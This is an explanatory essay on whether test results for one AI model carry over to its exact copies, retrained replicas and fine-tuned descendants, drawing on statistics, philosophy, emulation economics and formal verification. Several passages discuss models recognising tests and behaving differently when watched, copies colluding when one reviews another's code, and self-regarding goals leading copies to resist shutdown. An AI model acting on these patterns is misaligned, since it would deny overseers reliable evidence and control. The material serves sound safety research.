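# Does verifying one AI system justify trust in its copies?

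## What a copy is and what a verification shows

An AI model is a file of numbers and a program that runs it. Anyone with the file can duplicate it, run it on thousands of machines at once or train it further, and anyone with the code and training data can build a similar model from scratch. Testing is harder to scale. Developers and outside evaluators examine one model, usually before release, and reach a verdict on it. Whether that verdict justifies trust in the model's copies depends on what counts as a copy and what the testing showed.

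Suppose a laboratory tests a chat model for two months and finds that it refuses requests for help with weapons. The laboratory then serves the model to several million users. It also trains the model a little further on clinical paperwork for a hospital that wants a medical assistant. A year later, somebody accidentally deletes the original file, and the engineers try to recreate the model by rerunning the old training code on the old data. The public model, the hospital's version and the replacement have now all gone out under one product name, with a single set of test results. Only the public model had the weights that the laboratory tested, and even it ran with instructions and conversations that no tester had seen.

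### How a model comes about

A neural network, the kind of program behind current chat models, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in this calculation that training sets. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output, including those that developers save partway through training or after adapting a model to a new task. Two models are exact copies if their weights agree bit for bit. The original is the system that somebody tested or inspected.

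A model's weights come from training. Pretraining, a long first stage, starts with random weights and has the network predict the next word in a very large body of text. After each batch, the training run shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Post-training teaches it to do both, typically with examples of good answers and refusals, then with pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Models post-trained separately from the same base model are siblings. A model made by further training an earlier one, like the hospital's version, is a descendant of it.

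A seed, a number that the engineers pick at the start, determines all the random choices in a training run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses one seed for pretraining, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the texts, and another for post-training, which sets only the order of the examples. The training setup consists of the code, data, settings and starting weights. Running the training again produces a retrained replica, which is called a same-seed rerun if the engineers keep the old seed.

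Once training stops, the weights normally stay fixed. Each conversation runs in an instance, a process that applies the weights to a context made up of the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and any documents or stored notes. Millions of instances can run from the same weights, each with a different context.

### Degrees of sameness

These terms allow a rough ordering of the ways in which a second system can resemble the original.

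| Second system | What it shares with the original | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy in the same context | Weights, instructions, conversation, memory | Random word choices, small hardware effects |
| Exact copy in another context | Weights | Instructions, conversation, tools |
| Copy with new memories, or after further training | The weights it started from | Stored notes, or the weights themselves |
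| Sibling | The base model | Post-training data, or only its seed |
| Same-seed rerun | Code, data, settings, starting weights, data order | Hardware and software effects during training |
| Replica from a new seed | Code, data, settings | Starting weights, data order |
| Model trained on new data | Code and general design | Nearly everything learned |

Even copies at the top of the table can produce different output. Chat models usually pick each word at random, favoring the more probable ones, so the same model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Chang and colleagues therefore collect 20 responses to every prompt from every model. They still need a statistical correction, because this randomness keeps two identical models from agreeing perfectly.

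A change of context matters more. A model acting as an AI agent, with access to tools such as a web browser, often complies with harmful requests more readily than it does as a plain chatbot, even though its weights are the same.

The third line of the table combines two cases that engineers treat separately. An instance that accumulates notes about its work still runs on the tested weights, and erasing the notes restores its earlier state. Further training changes the weights, so the result is no longer an exact copy of anything the laboratory examined. But both kinds of system drift from the original with use, and a test done at the time of copying does not show how far they drift.

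Siblings and reruns are easy to confuse. Chang and colleagues liken two siblings that differ only in their post-training seed to identical twins, because both come from one pretraining run. A same-seed rerun takes nothing from the finished original. It repeats the recipe from the same starting point, and small differences in how the processors carry out the arithmetic can lead to a different model. The replacement model in the laboratory's story is a same-seed rerun if the engineers recorded the seed and a new-seed replica if they did not.

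The ordering reflects shared history, not similarity. A descendant that a client trained on bad data could easily behave worse than a replica trained from a new random seed.

### Why "the same AI" has no single meaning

Discussions of AI safety often switch from one line of that table to another without saying so. Hebbar's forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* tries to prevent this by distinguishing what the processes behind two actions can have in common. Both actions may come from the same weights, or only from models with a common pretraining run. They may share a context, meaning that the same text led to both. They may share activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes as it reads. The processes may also use the same bank of stored notes. Finally, training may have rewarded the two actions jointly, which gives the processes an incentive to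 work together.

In practice, two systems can be the same in one of these senses and different in another. Hebbar imagines Claude and GPT, models from different companies, taking turns in one conversation and being trained as a single player. Their weights differ, but they share the context and the reward. Conversely, one network can play the red, blue and green sides of a game, each with its own reward.

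Hebbar's post on collusion gives the example of a model that writes some code and is then told, in the same context, to check that code for security flaws. If the activations from the opening prompt contain a signal to misbehave, the model can use that signal both when it writes and when it reviews. Putting a new instruction at the very start of the reviewing context removes the shared activations, although the weights stay the same. Verifying that a model reviews other people's code well in a fresh context therefore doesn't show how it will review its own code in the context where it wrote it.

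In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical quaking aspens growing from one root system. The trees can be counted as many individuals, because felling one leaves the others standing, or as one, because they share genes and roots. A cutting planted in another valley would have Pando's genes but separate roots, while a foreign branch grafted onto a Pando trunk would depend on the shared roots despite its different genes. Kulveit considers "an individual" similarly ambiguous in AI, where it can mean one conversation, all conversations on one set of weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through successive updates. He adds that one network can support several characters, such as the polite assistant Claude and an imaginary sneaky counterpart called Fraud, and that further training could probably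 recreate one character on a different network.

The grove also shows why the right sense depends on the property being inspected. A genetic test on one trunk holds for all 47,000, but each trunk has to be checked separately for rot. Some properties of an AI system, such as the number of its weights, belong to the file, so every copy of the file shares them. Others, such as a willingness to deceive a particular user after a long argument, may depend on the context as much as on the weights.

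A model's opinion about its copies is poor evidence of how alike they are, because a developer can train the model to hold that opinion. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) sets out five rival definitions of what a model's "I" refers to: its weights, the running instance, the model family, its goal or its preferences. Under the weights definition, anything that runs the same weights is the same individual, and any change to the weights ends that individual. Under the instance definition, a second process is a different individual even if its context is identical. Hao and Ho trained five openly available models on each definition and then described to them another deployment, identical in every respect. Before this training, the models counted the other deployment as themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. Afterwards, models trained on the weights definition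 did so in 70% of responses, and models trained on the instance definition did so in 0%.

Philosophers and lawyers also differ over what counts as one AI system. In the abstract for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that people who chat with a language model are talking to a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation's memory thread, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If he is right, the laboratory's testers never tested the entities that its customers talk to. In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action of an AI to a responsible human, and "thick" identification sorts AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. A patient harmed by the hospital's version needs thin identification to know whom to sue.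 Applying a verdict about one system's values to another requires something closer to thick identification, which is much harder to achieve.

### What a verification delivers

A verification is any procedure that gives evidence or proof that a system has a stated property. Its result is complete only when it specifies the property, the inputs covered and the strength of the support. One complete result is "The model refused to explain how to make nerve agents in 10,000 out of 10,000 trials, with single English messages and the standard instructions." From this, a reader can see that the result doesn't cover other languages, long conversations or other instructions. "The model is safe" is incomplete because it doesn't properly specify the property, the inputs or the strength of the support.

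Most verification tests a model's behaviour on a sample of inputs. If a tester draws *n* inputs at random and the model fails on a share *p* of all such inputs, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Ten thousand trials without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.03%. A rate just below that limit would still produce nearly 1,500 failures in five million conversations. The calculation also assumes that users' requests resemble the tester's, but people trying to break a safeguard do not choose their requests at random.

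For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour testers find as only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. It cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o in April 2025, which reportedly missed a tendency to flatter users so strongly that the model affirmed self-harm in some cases. Because results can depend heavily on configuration, it also recommends that evaluators record the system's version and environment, the exact task, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the test to the risk. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether a second system matches the first in the respects that mattered to the test.

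Sampling has a further weakness when a model can recognise a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, the evaluation company Apollo Research saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Exact copying does not remove this weakness, because the deployed model can tell the two settings apart just as well, and millions of its conversations are real.

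Internal inspection means examining a model's weights and activations, for example to look for patterns that accompany deception. It can in principle reveal a disposition that no test prompt has triggered. Some developers use it alongside behavioural tests, but researchers do not yet know how much it adds to simpler methods.

Mathematical proof is the strongest form of support because it shows that every input in a stated set leads to an output with the property, leaving no sampling error. A proof about one set of weights holds for every exact copy over the same inputs, but it generally stops applying if training changes the weights. Researchers can prove modest properties of small networks, but no current method gives strong guarantees of this kind about the behaviour of the largest models.

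### Behaviour, values and trust

Even a flawless verification of an AI system can support different claims about its copy. The weakest is that the copy behaves like the original, which a tester can check by giving both the same inputs and comparing the outputs. A stronger claim is that the copy has the same values, meaning the stable dispositions that guide a system's choices across situations, including untested ones. Researchers disagree about whether present systems have coherent values at all.

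An experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) shows how one of the two claims can hold without the other. The researchers took branches of a single pretraining run that differed only in the last stretch of data, which was general web text in one branch and safety material in the other, and gave both identical post-training. After that, the safety branch did not refuse more on every benchmark. Yet in one comparison, the same further training lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 18.2 percentage points and the safety branch's by only 10.5. Similar scores before the further training would have been a poor guide to how each branch behaved after it.

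Even a copy with the same values as the original may not deserve the same trust, because trust also depends on what the system can do and who supervises it. Such a copy warrants more caution if it can alter patients' prescriptions without review. A copy with somewhat different values might be acceptable for sorting appointment letters under supervision.

One view is that trust in an AI system extends to its copies because they are the same program. The same weights perform the same computation on the same input, so whatever testers learned about the original also applies to every exact copy. Someone who counts the training setup as "the program" would extend this to retrained replicas. The opposing view is that trust does not extend to copies, because a training setup does not fully determine a model's values. Identical code and data can produce models that pass the same tests but behave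 differently elsewhere.

The remaining answer is that trust extends to another system only as far as someone has checked that it matches the tested one. On this view, the laboratory's verdict applies to the public service once the engineers confirm that the served weights match the tested file, and only for the kinds of conversation the tests included. The hospital's version needs new tests of whatever the extra training could have changed. For the replacement model, the old results mainly help testers decide what to test.

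## Arguments that copies share the values of their original

The case for trusting the copies of a tested system rests mainly on reasoning, much of it older than today's chat models. One argument concerns what it means for two systems to run the same program, and another concerns when a single observed case justifies a conclusion about a whole kind. Writers on the economics of copied minds have also described how large groups of copies might behave and how far they would trust one another.

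### The argument from the program

A model's weights define a function that takes a context and some random numbers for choosing among likely words, and returns a reply. Two exact copies have the same weights, so apart from small hardware effects they compute the same function. Anything true of that function holds for both copies, whoever runs them.

This argument covers more than a comparison of test results could, because values are a pattern in how *f* responds across all contexts, tested or not. If the original would lie to avoid being shut down in a situation no tester has imagined, the copy would lie there with the same probability. We can know that the two agree without knowing whether the original would lie.

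The argument extends the original's test results to the copy but does not make them any stronger. A tester who has seen 10,000 good answers from the original can claim only as much about the copy as about the original. Testing the copy as well checks that the copying worked, but otherwise gives the same evidence as testing the original for longer.

A user also interacts with only part of *f*. If an instance's context is *c*, its user interacts with *f*(*c*, ·), the function with *c* held fixed, while the user of a second instance interacts with *f*(*c*′, ·). These can be very different. For example, one instance may have instructions to act as a bank clerk and the other to play a murderer in a crime novel. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that both still have every disposition contained in *f*, much as a person who is formal at work and rude at home has one character. But a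 tester who only used *c* has seen how the system behaves as a clerk and knows little about how it behaves when playing the murderer.

The same argument applies to a retrained replica only if the training run uses the same seed and the hardware repeats every step of the arithmetic exactly. In this case the training run is the program and the weights are its output. A new seed is a different input, so the argument gives no reason to expect the same weights.

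### Why one specimen is sometimes enough

A defender therefore needs a different argument for replicas, and the natural one is that they belong to the same kind as the original. John Stuart Mill raised the underlying puzzle in *A System of Logic* (1843), where he asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for an induction when a vast number sometimes is not. When a careful chemist reports the properties of a newly discovered substance, other people accept that every sample will have them, even if the chemist examined only one. But people had seen black crows since the beginning of history, and Mill thought that all those sightings would not outweigh one reliable witness who had caught a grey crow in an unexplored region.

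The usual answer is that one specimen is enough when we already know that the kind is uniform in the relevant property. A kind can be uniform in one property and vary in another. Chemists know from other substances that pure samples of the same substance share a melting point, so one bar of pure copper is enough to establish the melting point of others. The bars may still differ in hardness, which depends on how the metal was worked. Similarly, one dissected crow is good evidence of how many chambers crows' hearts have but poor evidence of the colour of their feathers, because naturalists know that colour can vary within a bird species.

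A small calculation shows how much depends on this earlier knowledge. Suppose an observer gives probability *u* to the hypothesis that a kind is uniform, so that either all its members have a property or none do, with equal chances. If the kind is not uniform, each member has the property with probability ½, independently of the others. The observer examines one member and finds the property. The probability that the next member has it too is

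*u* × 1 + (1 − *u*) × ½ = (1 + *u*)/2.

The answer is 99% if *u* is 0.98, but stays at 50% if *u* is 0. The first specimen doesn't change *u*, because it was equally likely to have the property under both hypotheses. A second specimen with the property raises *u* to 2*u*/(1 + *u*), for example from 50% to about 67%.

For exact copies, the observer can set *u* close to 1 for any property that depends only on the weights, because copying guarantees uniformity. Retrained replicas have no such guarantee, and no amount of studying the original can show whether the training setup produces uniform values. To find out, someone has to train at least one more model and examine it.

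How far a test of one model generalizes also depends on the kind it is taken to represent. A chat model belongs to several kinds, including the exact copies of its weights, the products of its training setup, and the models from its developer. Models from a careful developer may vary as crows do, rather than being uniform like copper. A good record across many of them would then be some evidence about the next one, but testing a single model would not be enough.

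### Superorganisms and clans

The most detailed accounts of copied minds concern whole brain emulations, which are software models that would reproduce a person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person does. Nobody has built one of a human, but as a thought experiment, an emulation is the most favorable case for the argument from the program, because the original is a person with a known character and the copies start with all of that character.

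Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers copies made from a saved file of one emulated mind. Every copy begins with the same motives, loyalties and dispositions. An employer can run some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing their software directly, and then put fresh copies from the same file to work. An employer can't put a human candidate through such tests and then hire the candidate as he was before them.

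Shulman accepts that copies' values may change as their experiences differ. He proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh one from the file. If the testers have followed their test copies through a full working period, and no working copy runs for longer than that, the tests also cover some of the change that normally happens during work. The tests would not reveal changes that only an unusual assignment could cause.

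Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expects competition to favour such groups. An employer could save an emulation at its most rested and alert, copy it for each short job and delete the copy afterwards, which might multiply output severalfold. Employers could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and build the next generation from the best performers. These arrangements depend on workers who accept deletion, and members of a superorganism would cooperate where a self-concerned worker would try to escape.

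Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists the "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs that share a common goal, among the advantages of digital minds. Human organisations waste effort because their members want different things, and a copy clan would avoid that problem. Bostrom includes the common goal in the definition, so the passage gives no reason to think that copying produces one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, makes the stronger claim that digital minds could have well-aligned goals as a result of duplication. That claim needs an argument, and whether it is true depends on what the goals are.

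The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a society of emulations, or "ems", in which all the copies of one original human form a clan. Ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins, and clans handle finance, politics and wage bargaining for their members. But clans also promote unity by avoiding having their members argue or compete, and members bond better if they avoid meeting directly, so Hanson does not rely on shared origins alone to prevent conflict.

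Hanson's ems must also suspect that any unusual experience is a simulation designed to test their loyalty or extract secrets, according to the book's *Introduction*. Hanson expects this suspicion to make them especially loyal in unusual situations. This would help deter disloyalty, but it also makes the tests harder to interpret, as it does when chat models recognise a test.

In Hanson's account, copies start with the same memories, skills and personality, then diverge to different degrees. Most ems at any moment are "spurs", copies that split off for a task of a few hours and then end or retire, so they have little time to change. Others have careers of up to a century of subjective time. Whole teams are often copied together, and Hanson expects the new teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. He leaves open whether a copy's identity fades gradually or in sudden steps as it grows less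 like the others.

### Goals that refer to the self

Two copies with the same values can want incompatible things even before they diverge. Suppose an original wants "my own survival" and an operator copies it onto a second server. Call the two systems A and B. They have the same weights and would state their goal in the same words. The operator then announces that one of the servers has to close. A's best outcome is to keep running, but that would mean shutting down B, which is B's worst outcome.

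Philosophers call words such as "my", "here" and "now" indexical, because their reference depends on who uses them, where and when. A goal that contains such a word can be written as *v*(*w*, *i*), where *w* is the state of the world and *i* is the identity of the agent. A and B have the same *v*, as the argument from the program implies, but *v*(*w*, A) and *v*(*w*, B) can differ for the same world. If the original instead wants the forest to be preserved, *i* makes no difference. A and B then rank all outcomes in the same order, and neither has a preference about which server closes as long as the remaining system can protect the forest equally well.

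Survival is the standard example, but ordinary instructions can also contain a "my". Two copies that each want the best price for "my user" will bargain against each other if one represents the buyer and the other the seller. A laboratory may want a model that does whatever "my operator" asks. If a thief steals the weights, the stolen copy will have the same value but obey the thief, even if the laboratory verified the original correctly.

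One way to reconcile copies that have self-regarding goals is to give them a broader idea of the self. Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as continuing memories and intentions, rather than strict identity. An emulation with this view might regard its deletion and replacement by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a night out. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But Shulman points out that the survey did not ask about two copies existing side by side.

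Shulman gives the example of an emulation, A, who cares only about her future selves and creates two copies, B and C. She cares equally about both, so she would like them to care equally about each other. But if they inherit her outlook exactly, B will care only about B's future selves and C only about C's. Shulman therefore expects A to use psychological techniques to change her descendants' attitudes. In this case, copying the original's values faithfully would divide the copies, and they would be united only if someone altered those values.

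Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, considers building minds without self-interest. Large groups of people find it hard to cooperate even for a common benefit, because each person gains by leaving the work to others. Identical minds that share one goal system and have no interests of their own would not have that incentive. Sotala notes that almost any goal gives a system some reason to preserve itself, since a system that no longer exists can't pursue the goal. Having copies weakens that reason, because the others can still pursue the goal if one is lost. He allows that emulated humans might cooperate no better than people do now, because they would keep their human self-interest.

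Shared impersonal goals don't guarantee good teamwork either. Two copies that both want to save the forest may disagree about where to send the only firefighting plane, because one has a report of smoke in the north and the other in the south. In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly, and that property rights, contracts and trade already achieve much of the coordination that Shulman wants from shared values. So an observer who sees copies working together smoothly can't conclude that their values match, since good contracts alone may explain the cooperation.

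### Trust among copies and trust from outside

If A and B share an impersonal goal and each knows that the other has it, each has a good reason to rely on the other. A person deciding whether to rely on both of them also needs to know whether the goal is acceptable to her. If they want to preserve the forest even if the people in it die, she would be wrong to trust B even though A is right to.

Shulman suggests that a government could staff its police, army and civil service with billions of copies from a few tested files, and could even assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. It could use them to prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction, to uphold a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. The copies would be equally reliable for any of these purposes. Their unity could also make them more dangerous to outsiders. Shulman imagines a war in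 which a surprise attack destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would see a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could treat the losses as ordinary deletion and replace its members once it had more hardware.

Shulman considers a treaty between two distrustful states, each run by a different superorganism. He bases trust between the states on inspections and the presence of their own representatives, not on the agreement among each superorganism's members. Joint teams with members from both lineages would inspect for violations, and each member could independently alert the outside world. The members would communicate in short, public messages to prevent them from using codes. The teams would also regularly return to saved versions of themselves, so that neither state need fear what the other's inspectors might learn.

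In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) apply similar thinking to the inspection of private computers. A digital inspector would have full access, report only whether it had found criminal activity, and then discard its memories. Its source code could be public so that all parties could check how it works. They also warn that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, good or bad, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate their production.

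Hanson likewise gives outsiders reasons to trust a clan that have little to do with how well its members get along. Clans are legally liable for their members' actions and regulate their behaviour to protect the clan's reputation. Strong loyalty within a clan is partly a problem for outsiders. Hanson expects clan nepotism to cause more trouble than family nepotism does today, and thinks it could make professional experts less reliable. By the same reasoning, a copy is a poor auditor of another copy if their shared goal gives the auditor a reason to hide what it finds.

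Whether copies are riskier than a mixed group depends on how harm would occur. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of having dangerous values. If three systems are independent, there is a one in a million chance that all three are dangerous and about a 3% chance that at least one is. If the three are exact copies and their values depend only on their weights, both chances are 1%. Copies are therefore safer if a single bad system could do the damage alone, but riskier if safety depends on one system catching another. Failures shared by copies also occur in real use.

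### What the arguments assume

All the arguments for transfer depend on exact copying. The argument from the program does not allow for Bostrom's "almost identical", because a system with changed weights may compute a different function. The difference may be tiny in practice, but that claim needs its own evidence. Sotala discusses digital minds that modify themselves and want to keep their goals. They could try to prove formally that a change leaves the goals intact, or they could test altered copies intensively over a long period, because some changes may cause problems that appear only later.

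The argument that copies will agree because they share values also assumes that their goals don't refer to the self. Testers can check this by giving two copies a choice that benefits only one of them and seeing whether each copy chooses for itself. It isn't enough for a model to describe its goals in impersonal language.

Hanson disagrees with Shulman most sharply about the last assumption, that little changes after copying. Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small, fixed file that every part of a large system can easily access. If values are instead intertwined with the rest of the mind, parts that adapt to different local circumstances may develop different values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. Hanson concedes that workers copied from one intensely trained em will find it somewhat easier to coordinate on values.

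Bostrom's discussion of how minds acquire values supports Hanson's worry. Some newly hatched birds become attached to a suitable moving object they encounter on their first day. Their genes fix the tendency to form an attachment, and experience determines its object. Two copies of a mind that learns its goals this way would start with the same tendency, but they could end up with different final goals if each then met a different person. A test before that first meeting could reveal the tendency but not the goals.

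Deleting copies early limits such drift, but Hanson points out that it also sacrifices specialized skill. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. A single em that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist for that task. The operator of a present-day AI system faces a similar trade-off when deciding whether to let it keep notes or to train it on its work.

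## What logic proves about copies and their properties

For simple systems, logicians can work out exactly how much a small difference between two systems matters, a question that arguments about shared values leave unanswered. They write down everything a system can do and determine which of its properties still hold when a copy adds or drops a behavior.

### Exact, inexact and approximate copies

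Angius and Primiero's *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts* describes a program as a transition system, which is a set of states joined by arrows. Each state is labelled with what is true in it, and each arrow is a step the program can take. A behaviour is a path along the arrows. An exact copy has all the original's behaviours and no others, while an inexact copy has all of them and some new ones. An approximate copy shares some behaviours with the original, but each may have behaviours that the other lacks.

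"Exact" has a wider meaning here than it does for two files with the same weights. For example, Angius and Primiero treat a Pascal program and a C program that both compute factorials as copies because both follow the same specification. The C program in their manuscript uses an undeclared variable, so it wouldn't compile. The theorems don't account for such errors, because they compare specifications and assume that each program follows its own.

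Two chat models with the same weights, instructions and tools are exact copies in this sense too. If an engineer gives one of them a web browser and its old replies don't change, it becomes an inexact copy, because it can do everything it did before and also visit websites. Further training usually produces an approximate copy, which keeps some of the old replies and replaces others.

Under exact and inexact copying, a copy of a copy is also a copy of the original. This does not always hold for approximate copying, because B can share one behaviour with A and a different one with C even if A and C share none.

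### Safety and liveness

In *Copying Safety and Liveness Properties of Computational Artefacts*, Angius and Primiero ask which copies keep two kinds of property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A safety failure happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it, but no finite observation can prove a liveness failure, since the good event might still happen.

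Their running example is the control software of a microwave oven. A simplified version has three states:

- **Idle:** the door is closed and the microwaves are off.
- **Cooking:** the door is closed and the microwaves are on.
- **Open:** the door is open and the microwaves are off.

Arrows run both ways between Open and Idle, and between Idle and Cooking. The safety property is that the microwaves are never on while the door is open, which holds because no state combines the two. The liveness property is that whenever the oven starts cooking, it eventually returns to Idle, which holds because the only arrow out of Cooking leads to Idle.

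Suppose a programmer makes a copy with two identical Cooking states, each with arrows to and from Idle. The diagram looks different, but the behaviours are the same, so this is an exact copy and both properties hold. A second copy has an extra state in which the door is open and the microwaves are on, with an arrow to it from Cooking. It can still do everything the original does, but it can also reach this unsafe state two steps after starting, so it violates the safety property. A third copy has an extra arrow from Cooking back to itself. All of its states are safe, but it can cook forever, so it violates the liveness property. The second and third copies are inexact.

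An approximate copy might have a Grill state instead of the Open state. The behaviours it shares with the original still have both properties, but the original proof does not cover behaviours that involve the grill.

These results hold because safety and liveness are claims about every path. An exact copy has the same paths as the original, so it has the same properties. An inexact copy has additional paths, any of which could be a counterexample.

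A failure always carries over to an inexact copy, because the copy still contains the path on which the original failed. By the same reasoning, if the inexact copy has the property, so does the original. A laboratory that finds a dangerous behaviour in a plain chat model can therefore expect it in a version that only adds tools, but not finding one in the plain model doesn't rule it out in the version with tools. It would be better to verify the version with the most abilities and then release versions with some of them removed, though this works only if removing an ability doesn't change how the system uses the others. Neither inference is guaranteed for approximate copies, because a copy may drop the path on which the original failed.

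### Checking only what changed

Verifying an inexact copy from scratch would repeat much of the work already done on the original. Angius and Primiero give an algorithm that tries to avoid this:

1. Pair each state of the copy with every state of the original that has the same labels.
2. Delete a pair if the copy's state can take a step that its partner cannot match. Repeat this until every remaining pair can match each other's steps in the required direction.
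3. Collect the states of the copy that have lost their partners, since these are the ones that can lead to new behaviour, and build a smaller system from them.
4. Search the smaller system for a path that violates the property. Report either that the property holds or the path that breaks it.

For a liveness property, the last step is to look for a loop that the system could follow forever without the good event happening. For an approximate copy, the algorithm compares the copy only with the behaviours it shares with the original. Angius and Primiero prove that the running time is polynomial, so it grows fairly slowly with the size of the systems.

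The amount of rechecking avoided can still be small. In the three-state oven, adding an arrow out of Cooking leaves Cooking without a partner. Idle then loses its partner because it leads to Cooking, and Open loses its partner because it leads to Idle, so all three states need checking again.

The method also needs care when a property concerns the order of events. Suppose an oven must run its fan between cooking and shutting down for good, but the copy adds a direct arrow from cooking to shutdown. The shutdown state behaves as before, so it keeps its partner and stays out of the smaller system. A search that leaves out the shutdown state will miss the violation, because the violation is the step from cooking to shutdown.

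Angius and Primiero also describe how to build a copy that keeps chosen properties. The designer removes unwanted functions state by state, restoring any state whose removal breaks one of those properties. The designer may then add new functions, but only through states that meet the safety condition and leave the good event reachable. In their example, the designer removes the oven's error display and adds a grill.

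These methods require a complete list of states. A chat model has far too many possible contexts to list, and its output is partly random. A comparison of learned models therefore has to use probabilities.

### Four kinds of trustworthy copy

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, study systems that take a description of a case and give a probability for each possible output, such as the severity of a patient's hepatitis. They use "copy" loosely. It covers a model that a different learning algorithm produced from the same data, as well as one that the same algorithm produced from different data. The tester decides which outputs are relevant, and the copy can then stand in four relations to its original:

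- **Justifiably Trustworthy:** every output has the same probability in both systems.
- **Equally Trustworthy:** every relevant output has the same probability in both.
- **Weakly Trustworthy:** every relevant output is at least as probable in the copy as in the original, and both systems have the same set of possible outputs.
- **Almost Trustworthy:** every relevant output is at least as probable in the copy, but the sets of possible outputs may differ.

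Suppose a user asks a chat model how to make a nerve agent. The model can refuse, give a vague answer or give full instructions, and the tester checks only whether it refuses. The original model refuses with probability 0.98.

| System | Refusal | Vague answer | Full instructions | Relations to the original, regarding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | – |
| Copy A | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | All four |
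| Copy B | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Equally, Weakly and Almost |
| Copy C | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.009 | Weakly and Almost |
| Copy D | 0.97 | 0.020 | 0.010 | None |
| Copy E | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | Almost |

Copy E never helps with the nerve agent, but it is only Almost Trustworthy, not Weakly Trustworthy, because it lacks two of the original's possible outputs. The relations partly measure how closely a copy resembles the original, so a large improvement can lower its grade.

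Copy C, by contrast, is Weakly Trustworthy about refusal because it refuses more often than the original, but it also gives full instructions almost twice as often. Copy B gives them three times as often. The tester can exclude such copies by counting both refusals and vague answers as relevant. If neither becomes less probable, full instructions can't become more probable, because the three probabilities add up to 1. But Copy E would then fail, because its vague answers have all turned into refusals. If the tester counted all three outputs as relevant, only Copy A would pass, because no probability can rise unless another falls.

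All four relations take the original's quality for granted, so even a Justifiably Trustworthy copy is no safer than its original.

### Copies of copies

All four relations are transitive. For example, if a copy refuses at least as often as the original, and a second copy made from the first refuses at least as often as the first, then the second copy refuses at least as often as the original. If the testers used different sets of relevant outputs for the two comparisons, the conclusion covers only the outputs in both sets.

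Chaining works along one line of descent but not between lines. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two systems can start out identical and have descendants that never match again, even though every descendant is Almost Trustworthy with respect to its parent. Suppose two identical models each refuse with probability 0.98 and otherwise comply. Each new model in the first line halves its parent's probability of complying, so the refusal rate rises to 0.990 and then 0.995. Each new model in the second line cuts its parent's probability of complying by a third, so the refusal rate rises to about 0.987 and then 0.991. Every model is at least as cautious as its parent, but each model in the second line refuses less often than its counterpart in the first. Someone who checked only the first line would therefore overestimate the caution of the second.

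None of the four relations allows for even a slight shortfall, although measured probabilities rarely match exactly. In practice, a tester might accept a copy if its refusal probability is within some tolerance *e* of its parent's. These tolerances add up. If *p*₀ is the original's refusal probability and *p*ₙ is that of the *n*th copy in line, then

|*p*ₙ − *p*₀| ≤ |*p*₁ − *p*₀| + |*p*₂ − *p*₁| + … + |*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁| ≤ *ne*.

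With a tolerance of 0.01, ten copies in a row can each pass while the refusal probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. This worst case occurs when all the errors go in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel out, and the total would typically grow with the square root of *n*. But errors may not be independent if a company keeps training its model to be more helpful. Testers can avoid the problem by comparing every copy with the original instead of with its parent, so that any copy that passes is within *e* of the original.

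Each verdict also covers only the inputs the tester examined. Ceragioli and Primiero define the relations for a single input, then extend them to a set by requiring them to hold for every input in it. A copy that is Justifiably Trustworthy on a thousand requests may not be on the next one.

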